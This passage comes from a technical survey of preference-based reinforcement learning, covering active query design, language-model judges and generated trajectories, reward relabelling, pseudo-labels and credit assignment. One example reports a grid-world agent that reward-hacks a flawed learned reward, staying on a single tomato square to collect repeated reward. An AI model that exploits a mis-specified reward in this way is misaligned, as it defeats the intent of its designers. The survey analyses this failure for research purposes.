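An outer search looks for the setting whose best pair is most informative. Trying every setting would take too long, so CRED uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to the settings tried so far and uses it to predict a score $\mu$, with uncertainty $\sigma$, for any other setting. It then tries the setting with the largest $\mu+\kappa\sigma$, where the constant $\kappa$ controls how much the search explores uncertain settings.

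Tung and colleagues tested this in simulation with ten artificial users per task, each with different weights. They varied the wind strength for a lunar lander, the positions of objects on a table for a robot arm, and the street surfaces for a delivery robot. They measured accuracy as the correlation between true and learned rewards across a grid of feature values. CRED's final correlations were 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the delivery robot. It passed 0.95 within 4 queries for the lander and 10 for the table. A baseline similar to the 2017 training loop, which used a single setting and mostly followed the current reward estimate, levelled off at around 0.6.

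Removing either part of CRED, the choice of setting or the counterfactual trajectories, slowed learning or lowered final accuracy in every task. Picking settings at random also worked less well than searching for them, except in the delivery task, where random paths in random settings were competitive with CRED. Those paths didn't have to reach the customer, so they covered more combinations of features.

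A study with 25 people recruited on a university campus suggests that such paths are less useful outside simulation. Each participant answered six queries per task for each of the three methods. The table gives medians, and a lower workload is better.

| Measure | CRED | Random paths in random settings | Current estimate, one setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
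| Correlation with the true reward, delivery | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| "It was easy to choose" (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Mental workload | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |

The ease ratings matter most here because they measure ambiguity directly and come from people who didn't build the system. In the table task, CRED's lead over random paths was not statistically significant, despite the gap between the medians.

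The "true" rewards in this study came from the instructions. Tung and colleagues told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and mentioned that grass might use more energy. The reward they used for scoring penalised asphalt two and a half times as heavily as grass, which participants could not have known. The instructions, rather than the queries, may therefore explain some of the shortfall in correlation in the delivery task.

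CRED also needs someone to list the features, and a planner or reinforcement learning algorithm that can find good trajectories for any weights in any setting. Most robots don't have all of this at the start of training. For the lunar lander, CRED has to train policies with reinforcement learning just to construct questions. Tung and colleagues list the amount of computation as a limitation. The approach makes most sense for a robot that can already move well but hasn't yet learned its user's preferences.

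### Asking a language model for a better attempt

A language model's training text includes a lot about objects such as buttons and doors, so the model may be able to describe what success looks like before the robot has succeeded. Tu and colleagues use this knowledge in the method they developed after their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the scripted teacher on only 58.2% of ordinary queries.

Their method keeps an answer only if it passes the double check described earlier, in which the judge compares the two segments in both orders. This eliminates answers from a judge that always favours whichever segment comes first. It also removes many random errors, because two independent errors rarely coincide. If each reply were right 58.2% of the time, independently of the other, both would be right on 34% of queries and both wrong on 17%. The kept answers would be right about 66% of the time,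 close to the 64.8% that Tu and colleagues measured on the button task.

The language model then receives the segment it preferred as a list of coordinates and has to write a better one from the same initial state. A program checks the new segment's length and format. If it passes, it goes into the training data labeled as preferred over the original segment, without any judge comparing the two.

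Adding these pairs raised agreement with the scripted teacher on all four tasks that Tu and colleagues examined, as the percentages below show.

| Training data | Press a button | Open a door | Unlock a door | Pull a handle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-checked answers and generated pairs | 72.3 | 65.2 | 71.7 | 67.7 |
| Double-checked answers only | 64.8 | 60.6 | 66.3 | 65.9 |
| Unchecked answers and generated pairs | 63.1 | 60.1 | 66.3 | 61.1 |
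| Generated pairs only | 62.8 | 59.6 | 59.6 | 57.7 |

The generated pairs add 7.5 percentage points for the button, the best-known and most favourable result, but only 1.8 for the handle. They had a larger effect on the policy. When Tu and colleagues removed components one at a time, success rates were notably poor without the generated pairs. Agents that learned only from generated pairs often improved quickly at first and then became unstable, probably because these pairs show roughly where the hand should go but give little information about the mistakes the policy makes.

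The written segments don't have to be physically possible, because they contain positions but no actions and the reward model scores one state at a time. If the hand jumps half a metre between two steps, the reward model can still learn to give a high reward to a hand on a pressed button. The policy trains only on real experience, which contains no such jumps. This argument fails if the reward should depend on the actions, for example if people dislike a robot that uses too much force.

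The assumption that the written segment should be preferred is more doubtful. Tu and colleagues checked it by scoring the generated segments with the hidden reward. On average, these scored higher than the segments the language model had preferred, and about as high as or higher than those the scripted teacher preferred. But many individual segments can still be bad when the average is good. If the model misreads the coordinates and leaves the hand hovering beside the button, training still rewards hovering. The model will tend to repeat that misreading, whereas wrong answers from a judge that guesses partly cancel out.

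### Writing programs instead of coordinates

In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to produce trajectories before training starts. The model first divides the task into three to five phases, such as approaching a door, gripping the handle and pulling. It then writes Python code for each phase. Running this code with different starting positions and settings, such as the height from which the hand approaches, yields 200 varied trajectories.

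These examples go into the stored experience, where the selection rule can pair them with the robot's own attempts. Wang and colleagues intend them as anchors for comparison, not as perfect demonstrations. Some press the button, while others approach it and miss. A miss can still be useful because a judge who sees it next to random twitching has a clear reason to prefer it. The reward models also tend to disagree about such pairs, so selection by ensemble disagreement is likely to pick them early.

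A judge labels the generated trajectories like any others. If a mistake in the code makes the hand stop short of the door, the trajectory can lose the comparison, and the mistake does little harm. Tu and colleagues' method would record the same failure as a win.

Writing code should also make the movements more realistic than writing coordinates directly, since a loop that moves the hand a centimetre at a time can't skip half a metre. The prompt includes instructions to keep the motion smooth, avoid collisions with the table, and match actions to changes in position, but these instructions don't guarantee a realistic trajectory. In the door example, the program outputs the positions of both the handle and the hand, so a faulty program could describe a door that swings before anything touches it. Such errors matter more here than in Tu and colleagues' method. Wang and colleagues say the trajectories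 initialise the replay buffer, and if the policy also trains on them, impossible transitions would teach it false expectations about what its actions do.

### How PRIMT labels a pair

PRIMT replaces the human judge with two models. A language model receives the trajectories as lists of numbers, while a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, receives selected frames. A program selects the first and last frames, along with those where the robot nearly stops, where its motion changes abruptly and where one phase of movement ends and another begins.

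The two kinds of evidence fail on different pairs. In one example, two robots fail to open a door and end up in similar positions. The vision model can't rank them, but the language model detects from the coordinates that one hand moved steadily towards the handle. In another, a gripper takes hold of the hinge side of the door. The vision model detects the mistake, but the language model misses it.

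PRIMT queries each model several times with the trajectories in varying order and takes a majority vote. The confidence in the result is the mean of the average confidence stated in the winning replies and the share of all replies that agree with the majority. If four of five replies choose the first trajectory with an average stated confidence of 0.9, the confidence is $(0.9+0.8)/2=0.85$.

Probabilistic soft logic, a method for combining rules that can be partly true, then merges the two votes.

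- If the models agree and at least one is confident, their shared answer should win.
- If they disagree, the vision model should count for more when the frames look very different, and the language model when one trajectory is much jerkier than the other.
- If both lack confidence, the answer should be "undecided".

Suppose the vision model chooses the first trajectory with confidence 0.9 and the visual difference is 0.8. Its rule then requires a score of at least $0.9+0.8-1=0.7$ for the first trajectory. If the language model chooses the second with confidence 0.6 and the difference in jerkiness is 0.5, its rule requires a score of only $0.6+0.5-1=0.1$ for the second. The scores for "first", "second" and "undecided" must add up to 1, and the program chooses scores that break the rules as little as possible. Here the first trajectory wins with a score of at least 0.7.

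This elaborate procedure seems worthwhile. When Wang and colleagues gave the text and the images to a single model, the resulting policies were poor. Choosing the vote with the higher confidence also worked considerably worse than the soft rules.

### What the generated trajectories add

Wang and colleagues tested PRIMT on eight simulated tasks, using the PEBBLE algorithm for training and up to 20,000 queries per run. Six were robot manipulation tasks, three from Meta-World and three from ManiSkill, and the other two involved walking or balancing. PRIMT outperformed every other method that used a language or vision model as the judge. It came close to the performance of PEBBLE trained with a perfect scripted teacher, and beat it on two tasks.

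PRIMT's labels also agreed with a hidden reward more often than those from a vision model alone or from versions of PRIMT with a component removed. Its judges returned "undecided" less often than the vision model alone or PRIMT without generated trajectories. Wang and colleagues show these rates only in bar charts without percentages, so the size of the improvement is hard to tell.

As with CLARIFY, the answers to easy questions can be too predictable for the agent to learn much from them, so a better test is to remove the generated trajectories and measure the effect on the policy. Wang and colleagues did this on two tasks, opening a door and picking up an object, with five runs each. Without the generated trajectories, the agents learned more slowly at first but reached a similar final performance.

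On these two tasks, the generated trajectories saved time but had little effect on the final result, which fits the idea that early ambiguity wastes queries but doesn't usually stop learning. PRIMT also constructs trajectories by making small edits to preferred ones to show which steps mattered, and these edits had a larger effect on final performance.

Easier questions may also not explain the whole benefit, because PRIMT generally learned faster at the start than PEBBLE did with the scripted teacher, for which no question is difficult. The generated trajectories could explain part of it by giving the reward model examples of success before the robot has succeeded, although the edited trajectories may have helped too.

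Wang and colleagues found that Tu and colleagues' method learned slowly at first on the ManiSkill tasks, which have more complicated states and actions. They attribute this to the method's assumption that generated trajectories are always preferred, because the language model has trouble writing good coordinates for such tasks. The explanation is plausible, but Wang and colleagues' own method, PRIMT, also judged pairs from images and used edited trajectories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the assumption's effect. One could test that effect by training two agents on the same generated trajectories, labeling the trajectories as preferred automatically for one agent and judging each pair for the other.

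### What the language models cost

With GPT-4o, the model calls for an average PRIMT run cost about $120 on Meta-World and $80 on ManiSkill, compared with $83 and $55 for Tu and colleagues' method. PRIMT's final performance was 32% higher on Meta-World and 109% higher on ManiSkill. Wang and colleagues estimate that 20,000 human answers would cost $1,000 to $2,000, at 5 to 10 cents each, and put PRIMT's saving at over 92%. At 5 cents each, the saving on Meta-World would be 88%.

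In a test on opening a door and inserting a peg, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini reduced PRIMT's costs by 94% and its performance by 16% to 26%. A run would then cost roughly $5 to $7. Wang and colleagues call this a 13-fold improvement in efficiency, which is about four-fifths of the performance divided by 6% of the cost. The ratio is useful for someone who wants to try many tasks cheaply, but for a single robot that has to open a door reliably, paying another $100 or so for the larger model would usually be better.

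## What happens to past experience when the learned reward changes?

The rewards stored in an off-policy algorithm's replay buffer go out of date whenever the program refits the reward model. The program can keep fitting the reward model to people's old answers along with new ones, because someone who preferred one clip to another in the first batch presumably still does.

### What an outdated reward does to the learner

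Suppose an early reward model has accidentally learned to reward open grippers, as described earlier, and gives the button-pressing arm 0.8 per step for resting in a corner with its gripper open. Later answers correct this, and the refitted model gives the same behaviour 0.1 per step.

These numbers affect the policy through a value network, a neural network that serves as the value function. The program draws stored transitions at random and moves each of the network's estimates towards

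$$r+\gamma V(s'),$$

where $r$ is the stored reward, $\gamma$ the discount and $V(s')$ the current estimate for the next state. If the arm never leaves the corner, the next state is the same state, and the estimate settles at $V=r/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount of 0.99, a reward of 0.8 implies a value of 80, while 0.1 implies 10. If going to the button is worth 30, the arm should go there, but the outdated reward keeps it in the corner.

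New visits to the corner enter the buffer with the correct reward, so the error shrinks on its own, but slowly. The value network fits the average of the rewards it samples from the buffer. If the buffer contains 10,000 old visits, that average reaches 0.3, which implies a value of 30, only after the arm has spent another 25,000 steps in the corner.

Recomputing the stored rewards brings the average to 0.1 at once, but the value network still gives the corner a value of 80, so the first new target is $0.1+0.99\times 80=79.3$. Each round of updates removes 1% of the remaining error, and the value needs about 125 rounds to fall below 30. The policy can therefore keep optimizing for an old reward for a while after the correction.

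### Relabelling in PEBBLE

Reward relabelling recomputes the rewards stored with past transitions using the current reward model. *PEBBLE*, by Lee and colleagues, uses this method.

1. The buffer starts with the transitions from pre-training, which carry intrinsic rewards.
2. At fixed intervals, the teacher answers a batch of queries. For the four-legged robot, this means 70 queries every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 attempts.
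3. The program refits the reward model, drawing on all the answers so far.
4. It goes through the entire buffer and overwrites every stored reward with the refitted model's output.
5. The agent acts, and its new transitions enter the buffer with rewards from the same model.
6. Soft actor-critic trains the value network and the policy on random samples from the buffer, until the next batch of queries is due.

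With 1,400 queries, the four-legged robot's reward model is refit 20 times. Without the relabelling in step 4, the buffer would contain rewards from 20 different versions of the model, plus intrinsic rewards unrelated to the task. Relabelling also lets the policy learn the task from experience that the robot collected before anyone had specified the task.

Recomputing stored rewards adds a modest amount of computation. A Meta-World run with 10,000 queries in batches of 64 has about 156 refits, one every 2,400 steps. If the buffer keeps everything, the program recomputes about 31 million rewards. Over the same period, policy training processes about 192 million transitions if it updates once per step on a sample of 512. Each new reward also needs only a pass through three small networks, whereas a training update must compute gradients as well.

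Lee and colleagues' pre-training experiment, described earlier, also isolates the effect of relabelling. Of the two versions without pre-training, the one with relabelling did significantly better, although this is only one task. The experiment lacks a version that deletes old transitions after each refit, which would also remove the outdated rewards. Comparing relabelling with that version would show how much of the gain comes from keeping the old experience.

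*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, which uses a language model as the judge, still recomputes every reward in the buffer each time the reward model is refit.

Relabelling is possible because the program has the new reward function and the robot's surroundings behave as they did before. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) covers environments that change during training, including in how they respond to actions. Relabelling can't correct a transition that would now end in a different state, so the paper's method, DEER, changes how often the learner draws each transition. On four simulated robot tasks, DEER improved performance by 11.54% over the best existing replay methods.

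### Discarding old experience

On-policy algorithms largely avoid outdated rewards by using each batch of experience briefly and then discarding it. In *Learning Real-World Acrobatic Flight from Human Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) used PPO, an on-policy algorithm, to teach a drone to fly continuous vertical loops. In each round, 50 simulated drones fly 250 steps each, and PPO makes ten passes over the resulting 12,500 transitions before discarding them. The program refits the reward model every 400,000 steps, or about every 32 rounds, so hardly any transition is still in use when its reward goes out of date. The program keeps clips of older flights only for use in later queries.

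With 1,000 scripted answers, the best policies scored 382 on average over three runs, compared with 432 for PPO with a hand-written reward and 239 for an earlier on-policy preference method. The trained policies also flew the loops on a real drone.

The drawback is the amount of experience required. Training took 30 million steps, which would be about a week of continuous flight at the real drone's 50 commands per second. This hardly matters in a fast simulator, where training and labelling together took 4 hours and 43 minutes when a person supplied the 1,000 answers. Keeping old transitions would matter much more for a robot that has to learn on real hardware.

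Merk and colleagues compared only versions of PPO, so their results don't show whether an off-policy algorithm would have done better. Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE, which is off-policy, with an on-policy method on three walking and running tasks. PEBBLE with 1,400 queries matched soft actor-critic trained on the true reward, while the on-policy method with up to 2,100 queries fell short of PPO trained on the true reward. But PEBBLE also had pre-training and a different rule for choosing queries, so the gap doesn't measure only the value of reusing old experience.

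### Changing the goal of a past attempt

Researchers use the word "relabelling" for two other practices as well, and these solve different problems.

| Practice | What the program changes | Source of the new entry | What it mainly trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward relabelling | The reward of a stored transition | The current reward model | The policy |
| Hindsight experience replay | The goal of a past attempt | A state the agent reached in that attempt | The policy |
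| Pseudo-labelling | The missing answer to a query | The current reward model's prediction | The reward model |

Hindsight experience replay is for agents that can pursue many goals, such as moving the hand to any given position. The reward is 1 if the hand comes within a small distance of the goal and 0 otherwise, so an unskilled arm almost always gets 0. Suppose the goal is 30 cm to the left and the hand ends up 10 cm to the right. The program changes the goal in the record to the position the hand reached. The final step then earns a reward of 1, and the failed attempt becomes a good example of how to reach that position.

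*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that swapping goals leaves the definition of the reward intact, since the same distance rule applies to the new goal. The paper instead studies swapping preference vectors, which are lists of weights for several objectives. Changing those weights changes how much reward the same behaviour earns.

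Goal relabelling can also work alongside a learned reward. *Unsupervised Control through Non-Parametric Discriminative Rewards* (Warde-Farley, Van de Wiele et al., 2018) trained agents to reach a state shown in a goal image, using a learned similarity measure as the reward. For some attempts, the program replaces the goal with an image from near the end of the attempt and records a reward of 1, bypassing the learned measure and any error in it. PEBBLE can't do this because people's preferences often concern how the robot moves, not just where it ends up, and changing the goal of a clumsy backflip doesn't show what a good one looks like.

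### Answers predicted by the reward model

A buffer contains far more pairs of segments than people can judge. Park, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *SURF*, fill in some of the missing answers with the reward model's own predictions, known as pseudo-labels. If the model gives the first segment a probability above 0.5, the predicted answer is the first segment, and otherwise it is the second. The program uses the predicted answer only if the winner's probability exceeds a confidence threshold $\tau$, which is 0.99 or 0.999 depending on the task. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these thresholds require return differences of 4.6 and 6.9. The total loss is

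$$L=L_{\text{answered}}+\lambda L_{\text{predicted}},$$

where both parts are the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda=1$.

A pair that only just passes the 0.99 threshold has a slope of −0.01, compared with −0.27 for an answered pair with a prediction of 0.73, so one predicted answer changes the model very little. SURF partly compensates by drawing four unanswered pairs for every answered one, though it then drops those below the threshold.

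SURF also crops each segment to a shorter stretch and keeps the original answer, assuming that a small change in where the segments start and end wouldn't change a person's choice. From two 50-step segments, it might take steps 3 to 47 of one and 6 to 50 of the other. The two stretches must be equally long because the model compares sums of rewards. Cropping also strengthens the effect of some predicted answers. For example, if the returns differ by 5 for the full segments but only 3 for the cropped ones, the prediction falls from 0.993 to 0.953 and the slope goes from −0.007 to −0.047.

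Park and colleagues added SURF to PEBBLE and tested it with a perfect scripted teacher and five runs per method. On a window-opening task, SURF matched an agent trained on the true reward with 400 queries, whereas PEBBLE had needed 2,500. SURF matched agents trained on the true reward on four of six Meta-World tasks. On the walker with 100 queries, predicted answers and cropping each improved PEBBLE, and using both worked best. The gain was largest with budgets of 50 and 100 queries.

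Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, see no gain over PEBBLE in SURF's published curves for the four-legged robot. They also object that a predicted answer records only which trajectory won and discards the predicted rewards. They instead assume that people would prefer any trajectory they haven't judged, and use a loss that moves that trajectory's predicted rewards towards those of past winners. A second loss makes the distance between two states in the reward network's internal representation reflect how many actions separate them.

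On the four-legged robot, their agent reached a return of about 980, matching an agent trained on the true reward, while PEBBLE reached about 400. The gain is large, but they tested only two tasks and didn't rerun SURF themselves. Their assumption is also hard to accept early in training, when most of the unjudged trajectories show an arm twitching.

### How the reward model's mistakes spread

Relabelling makes every stored reward as accurate or inaccurate as the current reward model. If a refit wrongly assigns a reward of 0.8 to an open gripper, the program writes 0.8 into every stored transition with an open gripper, including those that previously had a more accurate reward. The error affects many transitions, but relabelling after the next good refit corrects it, and the wrong rewards never enter the reward model's training data.

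Predicted answers do enter that data. If the model is confident that the segment with the open gripper is preferred, the program adds more pairs with that answer, and training on them makes the model even more confident. A confidence threshold removes uncertain predictions but keeps confident ones that are wrong.

Park and colleagues found that thresholds of 0.97, 0.99 and 0.999 worked about equally well on the walker, but 0.95 did worse. Performance also dropped slightly when they used seven unanswered pairs per answered one instead of four, and they suspect that the model overfitted to the unanswered pairs. Both results are consistent with the idea that wrong pseudo-labels do harm, but they don't show how many pseudo-labels were wrong or whether the errors persisted. A more direct test would plant an error in the reward model, for example by answering the first 50 queries in favor of the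 open gripper, and then count how many correct answers it takes to remove the error with and without pseudo-labels.

*RIME*, by Cheng and colleagues, also uses the reward model's predictions to decide which human answers to discard or reverse. If the model assigns a probability of 0.999 to a person preferring the segment with the open gripper, and the person picks the other segment, the loss on that answer is 6.9. If that loss is above RIME's upper limit, RIME reverses the answer, even though the person was right. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that wrong selections accumulate, and they include two safeguards. The threshold for discarding answers is lenient at first and tightens over time, and the reward model gets a "warm start" by learning to predict the intrinsic reward during pre-training.

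The warm start reduced the performance drop described earlier, which came when training switched to a reward learned from partly wrong answers, and both robots recovered faster. This is only indirect evidence of how a flawed reward model affects a whole buffer, because PEBBLE also restarts its value network at the switch and RIME does not.

Cropping can introduce errors too. Kang, He and colleagues (2023), in *STRAPPER*, give the example of a car that drives straight but hits a pedestrian. People would prefer a car that swerves but hits nobody. If the crop cuts out the collision, people would prefer the straight-driving car, but the cropped pair keeps the original answer. Kang and colleagues call this the similarity trap, where two nearly identical segments can need opposite answers. A half-trained reward model tends to rate such segments equally, and training on its predictions reinforces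 the tie.

Kang and colleagues' remedy, peer regularisation, subtracts a second loss from the usual one, computed by matching a random pair of segments with the answer to a different pair. Suppose half of all answers favour the first segment. A model that predicts 0.5 everywhere has a loss of 0.69 on both parts, for a total of zero. A model that gives every recorded answer a probability of 0.9 has losses of 0.11 and 1.20, for a total of −1.10. Minimising the total therefore favours a model that tells pairs apart. Kang and colleagues report that their method, STRAPPER, consistently outperformed earlier ones. But the total keeps falling as predictions become more confident, even if the recorded answers are wrong, so peer regularisation addresses false ties better than confident mistakes.

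### Keeping predicted answers in check

Language-model researchers also use pseudo-labels. *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training* (2024) trains a reward model on human answers, then repeatedly has it label more pairs and retrains it on both sets of labels. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) argues that very noisy pseudo-labels do limited harm because their effects partly cancel out. This is true of random errors, but a reward model that favours an open gripper makes the same error on every pair, so its errors add up.

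*PerSPL* (2026), which learns individual users' preferences, limits how long an error can last by replacing all the predicted answers and restarting the reward model from random weights after each round. It also fits the conversion from reward scores to confidence using only pairs that people have answered, so the model's predictions can't directly inflate their own confidence. An error can still carry over to the next round through the predicted answers used in training.

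Merk and colleagues use new human answers more directly in their drone work. Before each refit, they test every reward model in the ensemble on the newest answers and restart the one that predicts them worst. This raised the average score on the loops from 154 to 382, though there were only three runs and their scores differed widely. On the simulated walker, the step made little difference (829 without it and 815 with it).

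When the program can't ask any more questions, it can assign cautious rewards to unlabelled data. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this by using a lower bound on the reward. In the earlier RUNE example, three reward models predicted 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. Instead of adding a bonus for their disagreement, the program could subtract the standard deviation of 0.36 from the mean of 0.40 and store 0.04. In a simulation with 20 repetitions, the cautious labels led to clearly higher returns than ordinary pseudo-labels. The labelled data there came from a nearly optimal policy and contained rewards instead of comparisons, so the method has yet to be tested on the poor early data of preference learning. *LEASE* (2024) is less cautious in one respect. It learns a model of the robot's surroundings from a fixed dataset and uses it to generate extra unlabelled segments, which adds that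 model's errors to the reward model's.

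## Why does a preference between trajectories not say which action mattered?

Relabelling updates the stored rewards to match the current reward model, but the model may still assign reward to the wrong steps, because many different step rewards can explain the same preference.

### Two kinds of credit assignment

Suppose the person prefers a segment in which the arm touches the button at step 20. When the program fits the reward model, it has to work out that the touch accounts for the preference, and not, say, the open gripper at step 3. This is called preference credit assignment.

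Temporal credit assignment means working out which earlier actions account for later reward, and it happens during policy training. Suppose the reward model gives 2 for touching the button and 0 for everything else. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value network learns that being ten steps away from the touch is worth about 1.8. The policy then learns to approach the button, although approaching it earns no reward itself.

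Researchers don't use these names consistently, so a paper that claims progress on temporal credit assignment may concern either problem. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Wei and colleagues, 2019), for example, uses the term for tracing a preference back to states and actions.

A policy is trained on the learned reward, so any mistake in preference credit assignment carries over to the policy. For example, in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) trained a reward model from scratch on simulated preferences between whole trajectories of an agent that waters tomatoes on a small grid by stepping on their squares. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but after 1,800 preferences the model gave a positive reward every time the agent entered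 a tomato square. In many of the compared pairs, the preferred trajectory had more tomato squares, which fits both the learned reward and the true one.

The policy trained on this reward stayed at a single tomato. An attempt lasts 100 steps, so if each step on a tomato earns 1 under the learned reward, staying put earns nearly 100, but it earns only 1 under the true reward. If there were ten tomatoes, watering each of them once would earn 10 under both. Staying put was the better choice under the learned reward, so a better reinforcement learning algorithm would only have learned to do it sooner.

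### A worked example with a mug

The smallest version of the problem has two segments of two steps each. In the first segment, a robot carries a mug smoothly (step $a$) and sets it down gently (step $b$). In the second, it carries the mug jerkily ($c$) and sets it down with a bump ($d$). The person prefers the first segment. The table shows three rewards that could explain this preference and, for each reward, the probability that the person prefers the first segment of a pair.

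| What the reward values | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | $(a,b)$ against $(c,d)$ | $(a,d)$ against $(c,b)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the carrying | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Only the setting down | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Both equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.5 |

All three rewards score the first segment 1 higher in the original comparison, so they all predict a 0.73 probability that a person will prefer it. Asking a thousand people the same question would measure that probability more accurately, but it wouldn't show whether they cared about the carrying or the setting down.

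The last column mixes the steps. One robot carries the mug smoothly and bumps it down, while the other carries it jerkily and sets it down gently. The three rewards now make different predictions. Let $a$ and $c$ be the rewards for carrying the mug smoothly and jerkily, and $b$ and $d$ the rewards for setting it down gently and bumping it down. The original comparison measures $a+b-c-d$, and the mixed one measures $a+d-c-b$. Half their sum is $a-c$, the value of carrying smoothly instead of jerkily, and half their difference is $b-d$, the value of a gentle landing instead of a bump. The program can therefore recover credit when the same steps recur in different combinations.

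This takes more than one answer because a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model sometimes picks the worse segment. Suppose only the first two rewards in the table are possible and they are equally plausible. Being 95% confident about which is correct then requires one side of the mixed comparison to lead by three answers, which takes about six answers on average.

A good selection rule would choose the mixed pair automatically, because if the three rewards are equally plausible, the information gain is about 0.11 bits for the mixed pair and zero for the original one. But the mixed pair is harder to judge, because each robot is better on a different criterion. Somebody who cares equally about both criteria would have to guess. Some of the queries that are most informative about credit are therefore ambiguous.

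Varied behaviour still helps with both problems. If the buffer shows the robot carrying and setting down mugs in many ways, rather than mostly twitching, the program can find pairs with a clear winner and pairs in which the robot carries the mug equally smoothly but sets it down differently.

### What comparisons can and cannot identify

Novoseller and colleagues describe each trajectory by counting how often it contains each combination of state and action. In the mug example, $(a,b)$ becomes $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(c,d)$ becomes $(0,0,1,1)$. The difference in return is

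$$d=\sum_k r_k\,(n^1_k-n^2_k),$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for combination $k$, and $n^1_k$ and $n^2_k$ are its counts in the two trajectories. Only the differences between counts affect the answer. If both trajectories contain a step equally often, comparing them provides no direct information about that step.

The original comparison in the mug example has the differences $(1,1,-1,-1)$, and the mixed one has $(1,-1,-1,1)$. These give two equations for four unknown rewards. For example, rewards of $(2,0,1,0)$ and $(1,1,0,1)$ give the same predictions for both comparisons. The difference between these reward functions doesn't matter if every attempt consists of one carrying step and one setting-down step. It does matter if the robot can choose to keep carrying, because the first makes another smooth carrying step worth 2 more than a gentle landing, while the second makes them equal. Comparing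 $(a,a)$ with $(a,b)$ would distinguish the two reward functions.

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual condition for recovering the weights of a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The feature differences between compared trajectories must span the whole feature space, which takes at least as many independent comparisons as there are features. This condition assumes that the exact answer probabilities are known, but a finite number of answers gives only estimates of them.

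Step counts in segments of equal length can never meet this condition. Each segment's counts add up to its length, so the differences between two segments' counts add up to zero, and four kinds of step allow at most three independent comparisons. These comparisons cannot determine a constant added to every step's reward, which, as noted earlier, has no effect on the predictions.

This is an example of reward ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) analyse it for several kinds of data, including trajectory comparisons, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, and point out that it can remain even with infinite data. They also study how it affects policy training, where it does no harm if all the rewards that fit the answers lead to the same best policy.

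Adding a constant to the reward at every step is harmless if every attempt lasts equally long, since it raises every return by the same amount. It can change the best policy if attempts can end early. Suppose pressing the button earns 10 and ends the attempt, while hovering earns nothing and can go on for 100 steps. With an extra 0.2 per step, an arm that presses at step 20 gets 14 and one that hovers for all 100 steps gets 20, so hovering now earns more than pressing at step 20.

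A negative constant can be just as harmful. If a walking robot earns 0.1 per step and a fall ends the attempt, its return is 10 for staying up for 100 steps and 0.5 for falling over at step 5. Subtracting 0.2 from every step's reward changes these returns to −10 and −0.5, so the robot does best by falling over immediately.

Christiano and colleagues (2017) shifted the learned rewards to a mean of zero, which sets the constant by convention rather than from evidence. Comparing attempts of different lengths would give evidence about which constant is right, provided that people judge attempts by summed reward.

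Some ambiguities change the credit of individual steps but barely affect the policy. Suppose the reward model mistakenly adds 1 when the hand enters the space above the button and subtracts 1 when it leaves. Any trajectory that starts and ends outside this space has the same return as it would without the error, so comparisons of such trajectories can't reveal it. The policy gains almost nothing from exploiting the error. With a discount of 0.99, entering and leaving ten steps later earns a net 0.1, because the later penalty is discounted more than the bonus. Short segments that show the hand entering but not leaving could reveal the error.

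More ambiguity remains when people judge by several objectives that they don't combine into one score. Drago and colleagues study judges who can also call two trajectories incomparable, for example because one is faster and the other safer. Under their model, the answers still determine the sum of the objectives. If there are two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the same answers.

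### Why fitted rewards tend to be flat

When many rewards fit the answers, the fitting procedure determines which of them the program ends up with. The cross-entropy loss depends on the step rewards only through the return difference $d$, and its slope with respect to $d$ is $P-y$. Raising the reward of any step in the first segment by a small amount raises $d$ by the same amount, and raising one in the second segment lowers it. So for every step $t$,

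$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^1_t,a^1_t)}=P-y,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \hat r(s^2_t,a^2_t)}=-(P-y).$$

The right-hand sides don't contain $t$. The touch at step 20 gets exactly the same push as the drifting at step 3.

Suppose the program stores a separate reward for each step, starts them all at zero, and fits one answer about two 25-step segments until $d=1$. Each step in the preferred segment ends up with a reward of 0.02, and each step in the other with −0.02. A reward of 1 for the touch and 0 for everything else would fit the answer equally well, but gradient descent starting from zero arrives at the solution that spreads the credit most evenly.

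Using a neural network also makes the predicted rewards flatter. The network applies the same weights to every step, and a robot's state changes little from one step to the next, so if the network has learned a smooth function, it gives neighbouring steps similar rewards.

Each query adjusts the rewards for all the actions in a segment equally, but over many queries the learned rewards can still differ, as in the mug example. If drifting appears about as often in preferred segments as in rejected ones, the increases and decreases in its reward roughly cancel. Touching the button ends up with a higher reward if it appears only in preferred segments, because every adjustment is then an increase. This works only if the queries show drifting both with and without a touch.

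Ensemble disagreement may not find the missing queries. If three reward models all split the credit evenly in the mug example, each predicts 0.5 for the mixed pair, so neither disagreement nor information gain would select that pair, even though it could expose the mistake. The models start from different random weights, which adds some variety but doesn't guarantee that they will divide the credit differently.

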